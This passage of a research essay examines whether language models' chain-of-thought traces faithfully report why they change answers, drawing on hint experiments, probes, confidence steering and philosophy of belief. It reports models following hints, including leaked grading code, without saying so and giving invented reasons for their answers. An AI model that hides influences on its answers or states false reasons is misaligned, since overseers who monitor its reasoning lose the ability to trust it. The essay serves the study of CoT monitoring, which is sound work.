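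According to the July post, the applicant's name also affected how often the model, after calling the applicant too senior for the role, went on to point out the value of seniority. This is an unmentioned influence on a reconsideration, the kind of influence the nudging account describes. However, there was no hinted answer, and the post gives no rate for these reversals.

### The argument from hints that fail

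Macar and colleagues also argue that a hint usually fails to change the answer, which would be strange if the trace served only to hide the hint's influence. They rely on Chua and Evans, who found that a professor's opinion changed R1's answer on 18.7% of the questions where the professor disagreed with it. Other hints changed R1's answer less often, down to 4.5% when a user asked whether it was sure.

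These figures show that models don't automatically adopt a hint, but they show much less about how a model wrote its trace when it did adopt one. A model could reject the professor's answer on four questions out of five, and on the fifth accept it immediately and write a trace that rationalizes it.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) describes a replication on thirty models, carried out largely by an automated system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Every model still followed some wrong hints, but models followed wrong hints less often than correct ones. This suggests a model's own assessment of the question still affects its answer, as expected if the reasoning is real.

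The comparison is not quite even, though, because a correct hint could switch an answer only on questions the model had first got wrong, where it was probably less sure of its answer. Models could also get these questions right on another try, through luck or better reasoning. In the replication, they answered about 41% of them correctly at least once in five tries without a hint. Some of the switches that appeared to follow a correct hint were therefore not caused by it.

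### One small model and some forty traces

All the transplanted traces came from one model, which learned to write them by imitating R1's traces and did not go through R1's reinforcement learning. Some of its uses of "Wait" may be a copied habit, more so than in a model that had learned from experience when rechecking helps. Chua and Evans noticed that, among models trained by imitating R1, the smaller ones tended to acknowledge hints less often than the larger ones.

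The sample is also slightly smaller than it appears. The re-run of the experiment found that the collection behind it lists 47 problems but contains only 38 different questions, because some occur more than once. The researchers chose the traces by hand, and chose questions on which this particular model was open to persuasion. The fact that the plain model accepted the transplanted text is therefore no guarantee that the reasoning was good. Qwen3-1.7B, which had played no part in the selection, went along with both hinted and correct traces on 18 of 35 questions. On seven it mostly resisted the hinted trace, and on six it mostly resisted the correct one. In both groups, it tended to resist the trace that contradicted its own initial leaning. (Its average of 77% for hinted traces conceals this split almost entirely.)

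Averaging could also hide abrupt switches within traces. If every trace jumped to the hinted answer at a single sentence, but at a different point in each, the average would still rise smoothly. Macar and colleagues partly guard against this by plotting ten traces separately. They say only that the rise is "usually" gradual, and the most likely exceptions are traces that narrate a revision.

The Redwood replication includes an R1 trace with a very abrupt switch. The question concerns an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin and is competent to do so. Leaked grading code in the prompt gives the answer as B, seeking a legal guardian for her. In its reasoning, R1 argues at length for option C, respecting her refusal. It mentions the code several times, writes that it shouldn't rely on it, and ends on C. The response then argues for a guardian and answers B without mentioning the code. This isn't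 a silent trace, because the reasoning discusses the hint. But it is hard to see the switch as a steady drift, since the reasoning still favored C when it ended.

The Mercury trace would probably fall between these extremes. After the opening figures, a plain model should choose B no more often than usual, and perhaps less often. After the sentence about noon, it might choose B much more often. That would be compatible with nudging if the professor's opinion had made the thought of noon more likely, but most of the hint's effect would have come at one point in the trace. Resampling just before and after the revision could detect this.

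## The view that leaving out the hint makes the trace incomplete, not false

Suppose the professor's opinion influenced the Mercury trace and the model never mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava would call the trace incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, since prose can only be a compressed record of what a model computes in parallel. The sentence about noon could accurately report part of what happened while leaving out the professor's influence.

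On this view, the usual hint score measures whether a model reports a known influence, which is useful to know, but not whether the text matches the computation behind the answer. A trace can also wrongly pass by citing a hint that didn't lead to the answer.

### Two other tests of the same traces

Zaman and Srivastava first tested three small non-reasoning models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B) on multi-step reasoning questions from ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA, which cover school science, and StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no puzzles. In nearly every setting, at least 80% of switched traces did not acknowledge the hint. The researchers then gave these traces two tests that don't depend on whether the hint appears.

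The first, called Filler Tokens, replaces the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace mattered, so it counts as faithful. Results varied widely. 58 of Llama-3.2-3B's 95 silent traces on ARC-Easy passed when the hint was black squares, but none of Gemma's 83 on StrategyQA passed when the hint came from a professor. Zaman and Srivastava later added a reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B. With the professor's hint, 31 of its 55 traces passed on OpenbookQA but only 13 of 110 on StrategyQA.

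The second test makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then asks for an answer with no trace. A trace passes if unlearning any single step changes that answer. Across the three question sets, 77% of Llama-3.2-3B's testable traces passed with the professor's hint, against 27% of Gemma's. The pass rate depends on the strength of the unlearning. When the researchers tuned the method for Gemma, it rose from 3% at the gentlest setting to 100% at the harshest. They sensibly chose settings meant to leave at least 95% of the model's other answers intact, but a different choice would have changed the reported pass rates.

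The two tests also pass mostly different traces. A trace passes the first test if the model needed it to reach the hinted answer. The second test applies only when the model gives the hinted answer with or without a trace. Neither test checks whether the stated reasons are true, so a made-up reason can pass if the model relies on it.

### Giving the model more chances to mention the hint

If compression explains the silence, a model should sometimes mention the hint when it has more room. Zaman and Srivastava considered allowing longer traces, but a model may stop early anyway, and forcing it to continue could produce unnatural text. They sampled 128 traces per question instead. Suppose $n$ of these end on the hinted answer and $c$ of the $n$ acknowledge the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ traces drawn from the $n$ acknowledges it, averaged over questions:

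$$\text{faithful@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Suppose ten Mercury traces end on B and two of them credit the professor. The chance of finding an acknowledgement is 20% with one draw, $1-70/210\approx 67\%$ with four, and $1-1/45\approx 98\%$ with eight.

With the professor's hint, Gemma came close to 90% at $k=16$, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. With metadata tags and black squares, most curves stayed almost flat, but Qwen-3-32B's rate rose for all three kinds of hint, and most for the professor's.

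Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many of the traces that omit the hint are merely incomplete, and in their abstract they attribute this to "tight token limits". But they never tested whether traces with more tokens would mention the hint. The samples that mention the professor were generated under the same limits as those that don't, so lack of space is a poor explanation for the omission. Reporting the professor's opinion also takes only about ten words. Compression would much better explain the omission of an influence that is diffuse or hard to put into words.

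They also discuss the possibility that the model is only occasionally faithful and faithful@k picks out the runs where it happens to be. They cite the steady rise with $k$ and the contrast between kinds of hint as evidence against this. But the rise is built into the formula, whose value can never fall as $k$ grows, and the contrast could come from different acknowledgement rates in single runs. In the single-run experiment on ARC-Easy, Gemma acknowledged the professor in 17% of switches and the metadata tag in 0.4%. If every trace had those chances, 16 draws would include at least one acknowledgement 95% of the time for the professor and 7% for the tag, which is roughly the pattern they report.

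The judge's errors are a further problem. Zaman and Srivastava compared its verdicts with their own labels on 100 traces. Only 36% of the traces it passed really acknowledged the hint, and it passed 11% of the traces that didn't. At that error rate, 16 draws from traces that never acknowledge the hint would include at least one false positive about 85% of the time. The flat curves show that the judge can't have erred this often for every kind of hint, but its errors may account for some of the rise for the professor hint. The two earlier tests are more reliable, because the researchers repeated them on traces with no hint words and found similar trends.

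### How much of the hint's effect the trace carries

The earlier finding that hints work partly through the text comes from a method called mediation analysis. Write $p_h(x,c)$ for the probability of the hinted answer after question $x$ and trace $c$, with $x_h$ and $c_h$ for the versions the hint produces. Zaman and Srivastava estimate two effects:

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\right]\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\right]$$

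The direct effect comes from adding the professor to the prompt while keeping the plain trace. The indirect effect comes from keeping the plain prompt and swapping in a hinted trace that never mentions the professor. The indirect effect was the larger for Llama-3-8B on two of the three question sets, and the direct effect was the larger for Gemma on two. Silent traces also made the other options less likely, which matters for revisions, since a revision has to dislodge an answer. (The hinted traces that Zaman and Srivastava print end by stating an answer. If those lines stayed in, the model may partly have been repeating them.)

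Qwen-3-32B behaved differently with metadata tags. Its indirect effect was negative, meaning that the hinted traces made the hinted answer less likely than the plain traces did. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a reasoning model's trace may work against such a hint. If the model still ends on the hinted answer, calling the trace "incomplete" understates the problem, because the omitted hint has overridden the reasoning in the trace.

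### The comparison with human explanations

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) defends traces more generally in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Checking whether a trace reflects how a model reached its answer requires knowing how the model reached it, and nobody does. Researchers therefore test whether the answer depends on anything besides the trace, which is easier to check.

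The essay argues that the answer's dependence on the trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for the trace to be honest. On an easy question, the model may know the answer at once. The trace and the answer then both accurately report what it knows, even though the answer doesn't depend on the trace. A model could also hide a second argument in the wording of the first and follow the hidden one. Its answer would depend entirely on the text, but the trace would still mislead a reader.

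People's explanations are incomplete too. A person's decision may depend on a huge number of factors, some of which the person isn't aware of, and listing the rest could take an absurd number of words. We don't normally expect people to give complete explanations, and nostalgebraist asks why we should expect them from a model. In the same essay, nostalgebraist accepts that models will disguise their reasoning if training rewards it strongly enough.

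The author later withdrew the essay's description of the 2023 experiments by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, but kept its conclusions. The essay had said that the trace stayed roughly the same while the answer changed, when in fact the models' reasoning shifted to support the biased answer. The correction matters for hints because a model whose explanation stays the same only omits the hint, whereas a model that adds new reasons because of the hint makes new claims, which may be false.

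### The case against treating a trace as an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that nobody should treat a trace as an explanation without checking it further. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought present it as a way to interpret models. Among papers on autonomous vehicles, 17 of 27 do.

Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful trace. Its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and the trace must disclose all the relevant causes. The last condition conflicts with Zaman and Srivastava's view less than it seems to, because Barez and colleagues say they don't read it "too stringently". They accept that a trace may fall well short of a one-to-one record of the computation and still give enough insight for the task. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the titles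 suggest, and is about which omissions matter. In the Mercury example, the professor raises the share of B answers from 5% to 60%, and it is hard to think of a sense of "relevant" that would exclude that influence.

They also draw the opposite lesson from human psychology. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but wrong explanations of their decisions. In split-brain patients, the hemisphere that controls language makes up reasons for actions that the other hemisphere started. These people sincerely name the wrong causes, which is more than an omission, so the comparison with humans excuses an incomplete account much better than an invented one.

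Barez and colleagues distinguish a causal trace, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful one. The Filler Tokens and mediation results show that many traces that omit the hint are causal in this sense, but whether they are faithful remains open.

A partial account may be good enough for oversight. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines only whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Its experiments suggest that they might.

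### When the model gives a reason for its change of mind

When a model narrates a change of mind, it usually gives a reason. Suppose it writes, "C fails because Mercury's day is longer from noon to noon." The claim about the planets is true, but the sentence also implies that the model gave up C because of this fact, which may be false.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deceptive behaviour in language models, sorts misleading accounts of reasoning into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion. Pragmatic distortion covers arguments that sound valid but stress the supporting considerations and play down the rest. Under this scheme, the Mercury trace's claim to rely only on the wording of the question is a fabrication. Its use of the argument about noon could be any of the three, depending on the role that argument actually played.

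*Would this change your answer?* gives an example that illustrates the difference, from Qwen3-8B with no planted hint. A user asks for a story about two shows from a list of 14. In all 30 responses, the model picks *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show in the list, and its trace gives the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The move didn't change the show's popularity, so popularity can't explain the drop.

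In the other example, the user wants an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson is a fascist dictator. The model wrote a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and 27 of the 30 traces didn't discuss how to portray him. When the researchers gave the character a fictional name, the peaceful version appeared only three times. The real Wilson's reputation had shaped the story, but most of the traces omitted that cause and included no false one in its place.

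Models also give false reasons when asked directly. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a thought into models' traces, such as an instruction to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists because of a hatred of humans. The models usually obeyed. Across 50 requests for such lists, when the researchers asked about the missing item, R1 disclosed the inserted reason an average of 5% of the time, and 35% of the time if the reason was more respectable. Otherwise models tended to give an unrelated reason, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists. The models gave these explanations afterwards, about text they hadn't written, so the results show only that a model can fill a gap in its explanation with an invented cause.

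Zaman and Srivastava print traces that follow a hint without mentioning it, and these include both bad and good reasons. One question asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, Llama or Gemma (the example doesn't specify which) answers "closed". With a hint in a metadata tag, the model answers "open" because the path must be unobstructed, which stretches the word to fit the hint. In another example, the model says without a hint that fossilised wood in Arizona points to an ancient desert. With a professor's hint, it correctly infers a forest because wood comes from trees, which is a good reason whoever suggested the answer. Neither trace revises itself, but a revision could use either kind of reason.

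Zaman and Srivastava also examined models' internal activity using the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate activations into likely output words. In traces that never mention the professor, words such as "professor" often appeared in the logit lens output around "however" and "on the other hand". This suggests the hint can be active just where a revision would omit it. But they started from places where hint words appeared and then looked at the surrounding text, so we don't know how often "however" occurs without hint words nearby. The pattern also varied between models and tasks.

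### Telling a partial cause from a false one

Defenders of the trace can reply that the argument about noon was one of the real causes of the switch. Zaman and Srivastava raise the possibility that a model follows several routes to an answer at once and writes down one that doesn't involve the hint. The professor and the argument about noon might each have pushed the model towards B.

To test the reply, one would vary the hint and the argument separately. An experimenter could insert the argument into some traces and, in others, regenerate any sentence that makes it. The following invented figures give the percentage of runs that end on B:

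| Role of the noon argument | Plain prompt, without it | Plain prompt, with it | Hinted prompt, without it | Hinted prompt, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False cause | 5 | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Partial cause | 5 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Cause only alongside the hint | 5 | 5 | 10 | 60 |

In the first row, the argument makes no difference, so a model that says the argument changed its mind has named a false cause. In the second row, the argument persuades the model even without the professor. The trace then leaves out an important influence but gives a real reason, so Zaman and Srivastava's description fits.

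The last row is the hardest to classify. The hinted model rarely reaches B without the argument, but the same argument has no effect when the prompt doesn't mention the professor. "C fails because of noon" therefore names a real cause, but one that works only in combination with the hint. A reader who doesn't know about the hint will expect the argument to defeat C without it. *Would this change your answer?* judges an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model does when the prompt changes. By that standard this explanation is misleading, because it presents the argument as enough to defeat C when, for this model, it wasn't.

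*Walk the Talk?* (2025) offers a way to score such cases. For each concept in a question, it compares the concept's measured effect on the answer with the effect that the model's explanations imply. An omitted cause, such as the professor, has a large measured effect and little or no implied effect. For a false cause, such as the argument about noon in the table's first row, the reverse is true. A trace can contain both errors.

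Such tests can mislead when the argument seems to make no difference. Barez and colleagues propose replacing a statement with its opposite and treating the original statement as irrelevant if the answer stays the same. But they also describe evidence that models have redundant routes to an answer, so that when one is blocked, another takes over. If the model still answers B without the argument about noon, the argument may have had no effect in the original trace, or the model may have reached B another way once the argument was gone. Edited traces, like transplanted ones, also have the weakness that the model might never have written them itself.

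## Whether the model held the first answer before giving it up

A sentence like "C fails because Mercury's day is longer from noon to noon" also implies that the model favoured C until then. In the Mercury trace, the only sign of this is the clause "so the answer looks like C". A person could write those words while believing them, trying out an idea, or already knowing the argument would end somewhere else.

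Philosophers have studied what it takes to believe something, rather than merely have it in mind, and what it takes for a belief to be based on a particular reason. Both questions apply to a sentence that reports a change of mind, and a trace can be right about one and wrong about the other.

### Believing an answer and merely writing it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case, whether or not one is thinking about it. Dispositional accounts identify a belief with tendencies, such as agreeing when asked, being surprised if the belief proves false, and relying on it when making plans. Representational accounts require a stored representation of the fact that also plays the right role, for example by being available for inferences. On either account, a sentence with no further effects doesn't amount to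 a belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* similarly describes beliefs as fixed points in deliberation, which people treat as true wherever they are relevant.

Whether language models have beliefs at all is disputed. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) asks whether a model's internal representations can count as beliefs if they don't guide its behaviour stably from one prompt to the next. An experimenter could test for this stability by stopping the Mercury trace just before "Wait" and asking several questions, each in a fresh copy of the conversation. A model that holds C should name Venus as the planet with the longest day, say that Mercury's day is shorter than Venus's, and prefer a bet on C to the same bet on B. If it gives C only when it has to fill in the answer, it may just be continuing from its own last sentence.

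Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind, though not on revisions. They put 16 differently framed requests to each model about each of 500 cases, in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all its responses to a case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they modelled the chance $p_j$ of a yes as

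$$\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ describe how the model turns its belief into that decision. They estimated $z$ from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. In this limited sense, it is reasonable to speak of what a strong model believes.

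Smolin and Wilder also let models reason for a while, then continued the same partial reasoning in several separate copies. The models' beliefs changed meaningfully as they reasoned, so it can be useful to assign a belief to one instance of a model, meaning the model together with the text before it, instead of to the model in general. In a hint experiment, even if the model answers C without the professor's hint, the hinted run is a different instance and may never have held C.

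Belief also comes in degrees. If the model assigns Venus a 45% probability and each other planet less, it will answer C when forced to choose, even though C is, by its own estimate, more likely to be wrong than right. Switching to B is then hardly a change of mind.

A model can assign an answer a high probability and still give it up easily. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a belief's stability as the share, of all the statements a model doesn't disbelieve, that the model could assume true without giving up the belief. Among equally probable beliefs, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of model and subject combinations. A model that drops C after one doubt may therefore have believed it beforehand.

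### Reading the answer partway through a trace

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the answers of two large reasoning models through their traces, without planting any hints. The models were the full-sized DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in a trace, the researchers used three methods:

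- A probe read the activations up to that point and gave a probability for each option. It had learned to predict the model's final answer.
- Forced answering cut off the trace and made the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer the model seemed to be heading for, if there was one.

The probe had to combine activations from many tokens. A simpler probe that read one token at a time was right only 32% of the time on R1's MMLU traces, barely better than chance, while the combined version was right 88% of the time. The answer is evidently not readable at every token, which may also help explain why Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes could no longer detect the hinted option in the middle of Qwen's traces.

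On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, well before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates, so the models seem to have needed their traces for those questions.

Two of R1's MMLU traces show the difference. In one, about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in option B was over 90% before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's reading did not change. The other trace was about what a line of Python 3 code prints. The probe's top answer was at first the one that fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the reasoning turned to how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer. A real revision in the Mercury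 trace would look much like this second case, since it also depends on a closer reading of the question.

### Revisions in traces where the probe never wavers

Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini mark each step at which a model corrected itself, had a new insight or questioned its earlier reasoning. They then separated the traces in which the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability throughout. If the probe is right, the model never held another answer in these traces, even where it narrates changing its answer.

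| Model, on MMLU | Traces above 90% throughout | Revision points per step in those traces | Revision points per step in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 124 of 514 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

The abstract puts the result more strongly, with revision points appearing "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. A factor of about two doesn't support that. R1's overall rate was 0.038 revision points per step, which makes it possible to work out the share $w$ of all steps that came from the confident traces:

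$$0.020\,w+0.045\,(1-w)=0.038,\qquad w\approx 0.28$$

The confident traces then contain $0.28\times 0.020/0.038\approx 15\%$ of R1's revision points and, by the same calculation, about 10% of GPT-OSS's. Both shares are minorities, but they are too large for a monitor to assume that a narrated revision always reflects real uncertainty.

The other traces are a mixed group. They include any trace in which the probe starts at 85% for B and rises steadily, even though the model never favoured another answer. Harder questions probably also lead to both lower confidence and more second thoughts, so the link between the two could hold across questions without showing what happened at any particular "Wait".

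Boppana and colleagues did look for a link within traces. They counted a shift when the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 percentage points between consecutive steps, then checked whether a revision point followed within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, revision points seemed to come before shifts. The results also changed a good deal with the size of the window and the threshold, and the researchers conclude that the timing varies between responses, datasets and models. (Some of these shifts may also be jumps in confidence in an answer the model already favoured, which would not be changes of mind.)

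It is also unclear how far the probe measures belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. There is some evidence of uniformity, since the version of the probe trained on R1's MMLU traces was still 68% accurate on GPQA-Diamond. But Boppana and colleagues didn't test use, which would mean changing the activations the probe reads to see whether the answer also changed.

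The probe also learned to predict a model's final answer, which may differ from the one the model favours at the moment. This could be an advantage with hints. If the Mercury model had settled on B from the start, the probe might give B over 90% even while the text favoured Venus and forced answering gave C. Sorting hinted traces by the probe's predictions would test the early-choice view more directly than probes that predict whether a model will follow a hint. The experimenter would first have to check that a probe trained on plain prompts still works when the prompt contains a hint.

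### "Wait" after an answer the model keeps

Boppana and colleagues don't report how many of their revision points came with a new answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, give a much better idea of how often this happens, though they also studied prompts without hints. They collected more than 9,000 traces from three open-weight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. With the help of a language model, they marked every answer proposal, meaning a sentence that arrives at an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop.

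| Model | Runs that propose only one distinct answer | Average number of proposals in those runs | Proposals before the last that lead to "Wait", "But" or a similar word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 60.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 52.2% |
| R1-derived Qwen 32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 61.8% |

In a typical run, the model reaches an answer, questions it and reaches it again several times. The averages imply that roughly 70–75% of the proposals before the last one in each run come from runs where the model proposes only one answer. The model also repeats answers in runs with two or more, so most uses of "Wait" after an answer don't lead to a different one.

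A model that appears to doubt its answer may have held it all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes a ladder is stable but still checks it before climbing, because so much depends on it. Some of the apparent doubt in reasoning traces could be this kind of checking, which training on correct final answers would presumably encourage.

The Mercury trace belongs to the minority of runs with two answers, so findings about "Wait" in general may not apply to it. On the two multiple-choice sets, which are closest to the usual hint experiments, models proposed more than one answer in 9% to 21% of runs, depending on the model and the set. The true share of runs with some change of mind is probably higher, because Cheng and colleagues told their judge to skip hedged guesses such as "maybe the answer is C", and because a model may favour an option for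 a while without proposing it.

### Turning a model's confidence up and down

Cheng and colleagues also studied why a model stops at one proposal and carries on after another. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal. They then averaged the activations behind 100 high ratings and, separately, 100 low ones, and took the difference as a "confidence direction". Adding this direction at the end of a proposal lowered the chance that the next word was "Wait" or a similar word by 22–34 percentage points, depending on the model. Subtracting it raised the chance by 36–42 points.

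In one example, Olmo 3 proposed 107 as the answer to a competition problem, then expressed doubt because an Olympiad problem might have a smaller solution. When the researchers raised its confidence, it repeated the proposal, wrote that it had consistently arrived at that answer, and stopped.

This is good evidence that a drop in something like confidence can make a model write "Wait", but the effect on the answer was much smaller. Cheng and colleagues let the model continue from wrong proposals on questions where it had found the right answer at some point, in that run or another. Without steering, 16–17% of continuations ended on the right answer. With a milder but continuous reduction in confidence, 18–19% did, and at least 70% still ended on the answer they had started from. Across mid-trace proposals in general, the same reduction added an average of three to six further proposals.

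A hint could work partly by changing the model's confidence. The professor's support for B might make the model less confident in C, so it writes "Wait" after C, and then more confident in B, so it stops there. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this, and they caution that steering may use the direction in ways a model doesn't naturally use it. Lower confidence in C also wouldn't explain why the model turned to B instead of A or D.

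The answer after a revision may not be a belief either. Cheng and colleagues noticed that models sometimes stop without sounding confident, saying they have spent a long time on the problem and will go with a particular answer. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means deciding to stop inquiring and act as though the matter were settled. A model could hold C weakly, come to doubt it, and accept B because an expert favours it, without believing either answer.

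### Whether the new answer rests on the stated reason

Even if the model believed C and then B, the argument about noon may not be why it came to believe B. Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye gives the example of two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in a course and believe they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her results, while Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Either could point to their excellent results if asked for a reason.

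*Epistemic Reasons II* distinguishes a person's own reasons for a belief from its other causes. Bobby thinks he will meet an old friend again because a fortune cookie said so, which is a poor reason but still his own. Jessie has some groundless beliefs because of a brain lesion, which explains them but isn't her reason for them. A hint could act as a reason or as another kind of cause. If the model takes the professor to be an authority and infers B, the professor's opinion is the model's reason. If the opinion only makes some thoughts more likely than others, it is more like Jessie's lesion.

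On most accounts, a belief rests on a reason only if the reason causes it, but many causes of a belief are not reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* quotes an example from Alvin Plantinga in which he suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief, but the belief rests on the pain.

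The professor might play Sylvia's part in the Mercury trace. The professor's opinion would bring noon to mind, and what the model then worked out about noon would persuade it of B. The hint would have caused the revision, but the answer would still rest on the reason in the trace. This is the most favourable reading of an unacknowledged revision. The hint would still matter to a monitor, since the same professor could have brought a bad argument to mind without being acknowledged in the trace.

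Kevin McCain's theory of basing, described in the same encyclopedia entry, comes close to an experimental design. Roughly, a belief rests on a set of reasons if each reason directly causes it and the set would be enough to maintain it if every other direct cause were removed. If the professor's opinion and the argument about noon both directly affect the answer, but the argument works only alongside the opinion, B rests on the two together. If the argument would have been enough by itself, B rests on the argument, even if the professor's opinion also contributed. For a language model, "enough" would have to be defined by how often the model answers B.

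The closest parallel to a hint-driven revision is Keith Lehrer's case of the superstitious lawyer. The lawyer's client has apparently committed eight murders. The lawyer reads the cards, in which he has complete faith, and comes to believe that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves it. He sees that the argument is sound, but it could never have convinced him without the cards, because he so badly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found.

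Lehrer thinks the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees. He holds that if the cards alone fix the belief, the lawyer neither knows nor justifiably believes that the client is innocent. Some theories support Lehrer's view because they count a belief as based on whatever reasons the believer considers good. By that standard, a model that settled on B because of the professor, and then endorsed the argument about noon, would hold B on the basis of the argument. That standard is too generous for monitoring because the lawyer's belief follows the cards. If they had indicated guilt, the same sound argument would not have convinced him.

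Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a more useful standard, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would be disposed to give up or revise the belief on losing that reason. One could tell the Mercury model, after it answers, that "day" here means a full turn relative to the stars. If it kept B, B probably didn't rest on the argument about noon. Going back to C would be weaker evidence that it did, because the correction itself points to Venus. (Testing whether a model's answer changes when an experimenter removes the revision from its trace relies on a similar idea.)

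### A real shift with more than one possible cause

Suppose that a hinted Mercury trace passes every test for a first belief. The probe gives C 90% until "Wait", forced answers agree, and the model answers related questions as though Venus were right. After the sentence about noon, everything points to B. The model has then really changed its mind, but at least three explanations remain:

- The model thought of noon without the professor's help and found the argument convincing, as in some of the five plain runs out of 100 that reached B.
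- The professor's opinion made the model think of noon, and the argument did the rest.
- At "Wait", the model drew on the professor's opinion again and adopted B, and the argument about noon contributed nothing.

The probe's readings could be identical in all three cases, because they track which answer the model favours, and the explanations differ only in what caused the model to switch. The studies by Boppana et al. and Cheng et al. can't distinguish between these explanations, because neither study planted a hint. At most, they show that some narrated revisions come with internal shifts.

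The timing of the shift would narrow the possible explanations a little. If the probe's prediction changed to B before the trace mentioned noon, the written argument couldn't have started the shift, though it could still have sustained it. The model might also have worked out the point about noon internally before writing it down. A shift before the written argument is quite plausible for R1 on MMLU, where reconsiderations tended to follow shifts.

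The experiment that varies the hint and the argument separately would reveal more. If the sentence about noon raises the probability of B much less when the prompt doesn't mention the professor, most of the shift depends on the professor. If it raises the probability as much either way, the argument can shift the model toward B by itself. The professor may still have led the model to make the argument. Testing that would require counting how often the model makes it with and without the hint.

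## Whether the written revision changes the final answer

Even if the Mercury model really did give up C at "Wait", it might have answered B whatever it wrote next, or even if it had written nothing more. To find out, an experimenter has to alter or remove the revision and see whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava's Filler Tokens test removes the whole trace, so it can't show whether one passage in it affected the answer.

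### Scoring one step at a time

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose a True-Thinking Score for single sentences in a reasoning trace. They stop the trace after the sentence, add the words "The final result is", and measure how much probability the model gives to the answer it reached at the end of the full trace. They then change the numbers in the sentence by one, two or three and measure again. They make this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps as the model wrote them and once with the numbers in those steps changed too.

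Let $s$ be the original sentence and $s'$ the altered one. Write $p_1$ for the probability of the final answer when the earlier steps are intact, and $p_0$ for its probability when they are altered. The score is then

$$\text{TTS}(s)=\frac{1}{2}\Big(\big|p_1(s)-p_1(s')\big|+\big|p_0(s)-p_0(s')\big|\Big)$$

The first difference measures whether the model needs the sentence to reach the answer when the earlier steps are sound. The second measures whether the sentence can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are unreliable. Suppose altering a sentence lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.94 with the earlier steps intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 with them altered. The score is $(0.01+0.40)/2=0.205$. The sentence would look useless by the first difference alone, because the earlier steps already contain enough to reach the answer. Since the formula takes absolute values,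 a sentence scores the same whether it raises or lowers the probability of the final answer by a given amount.

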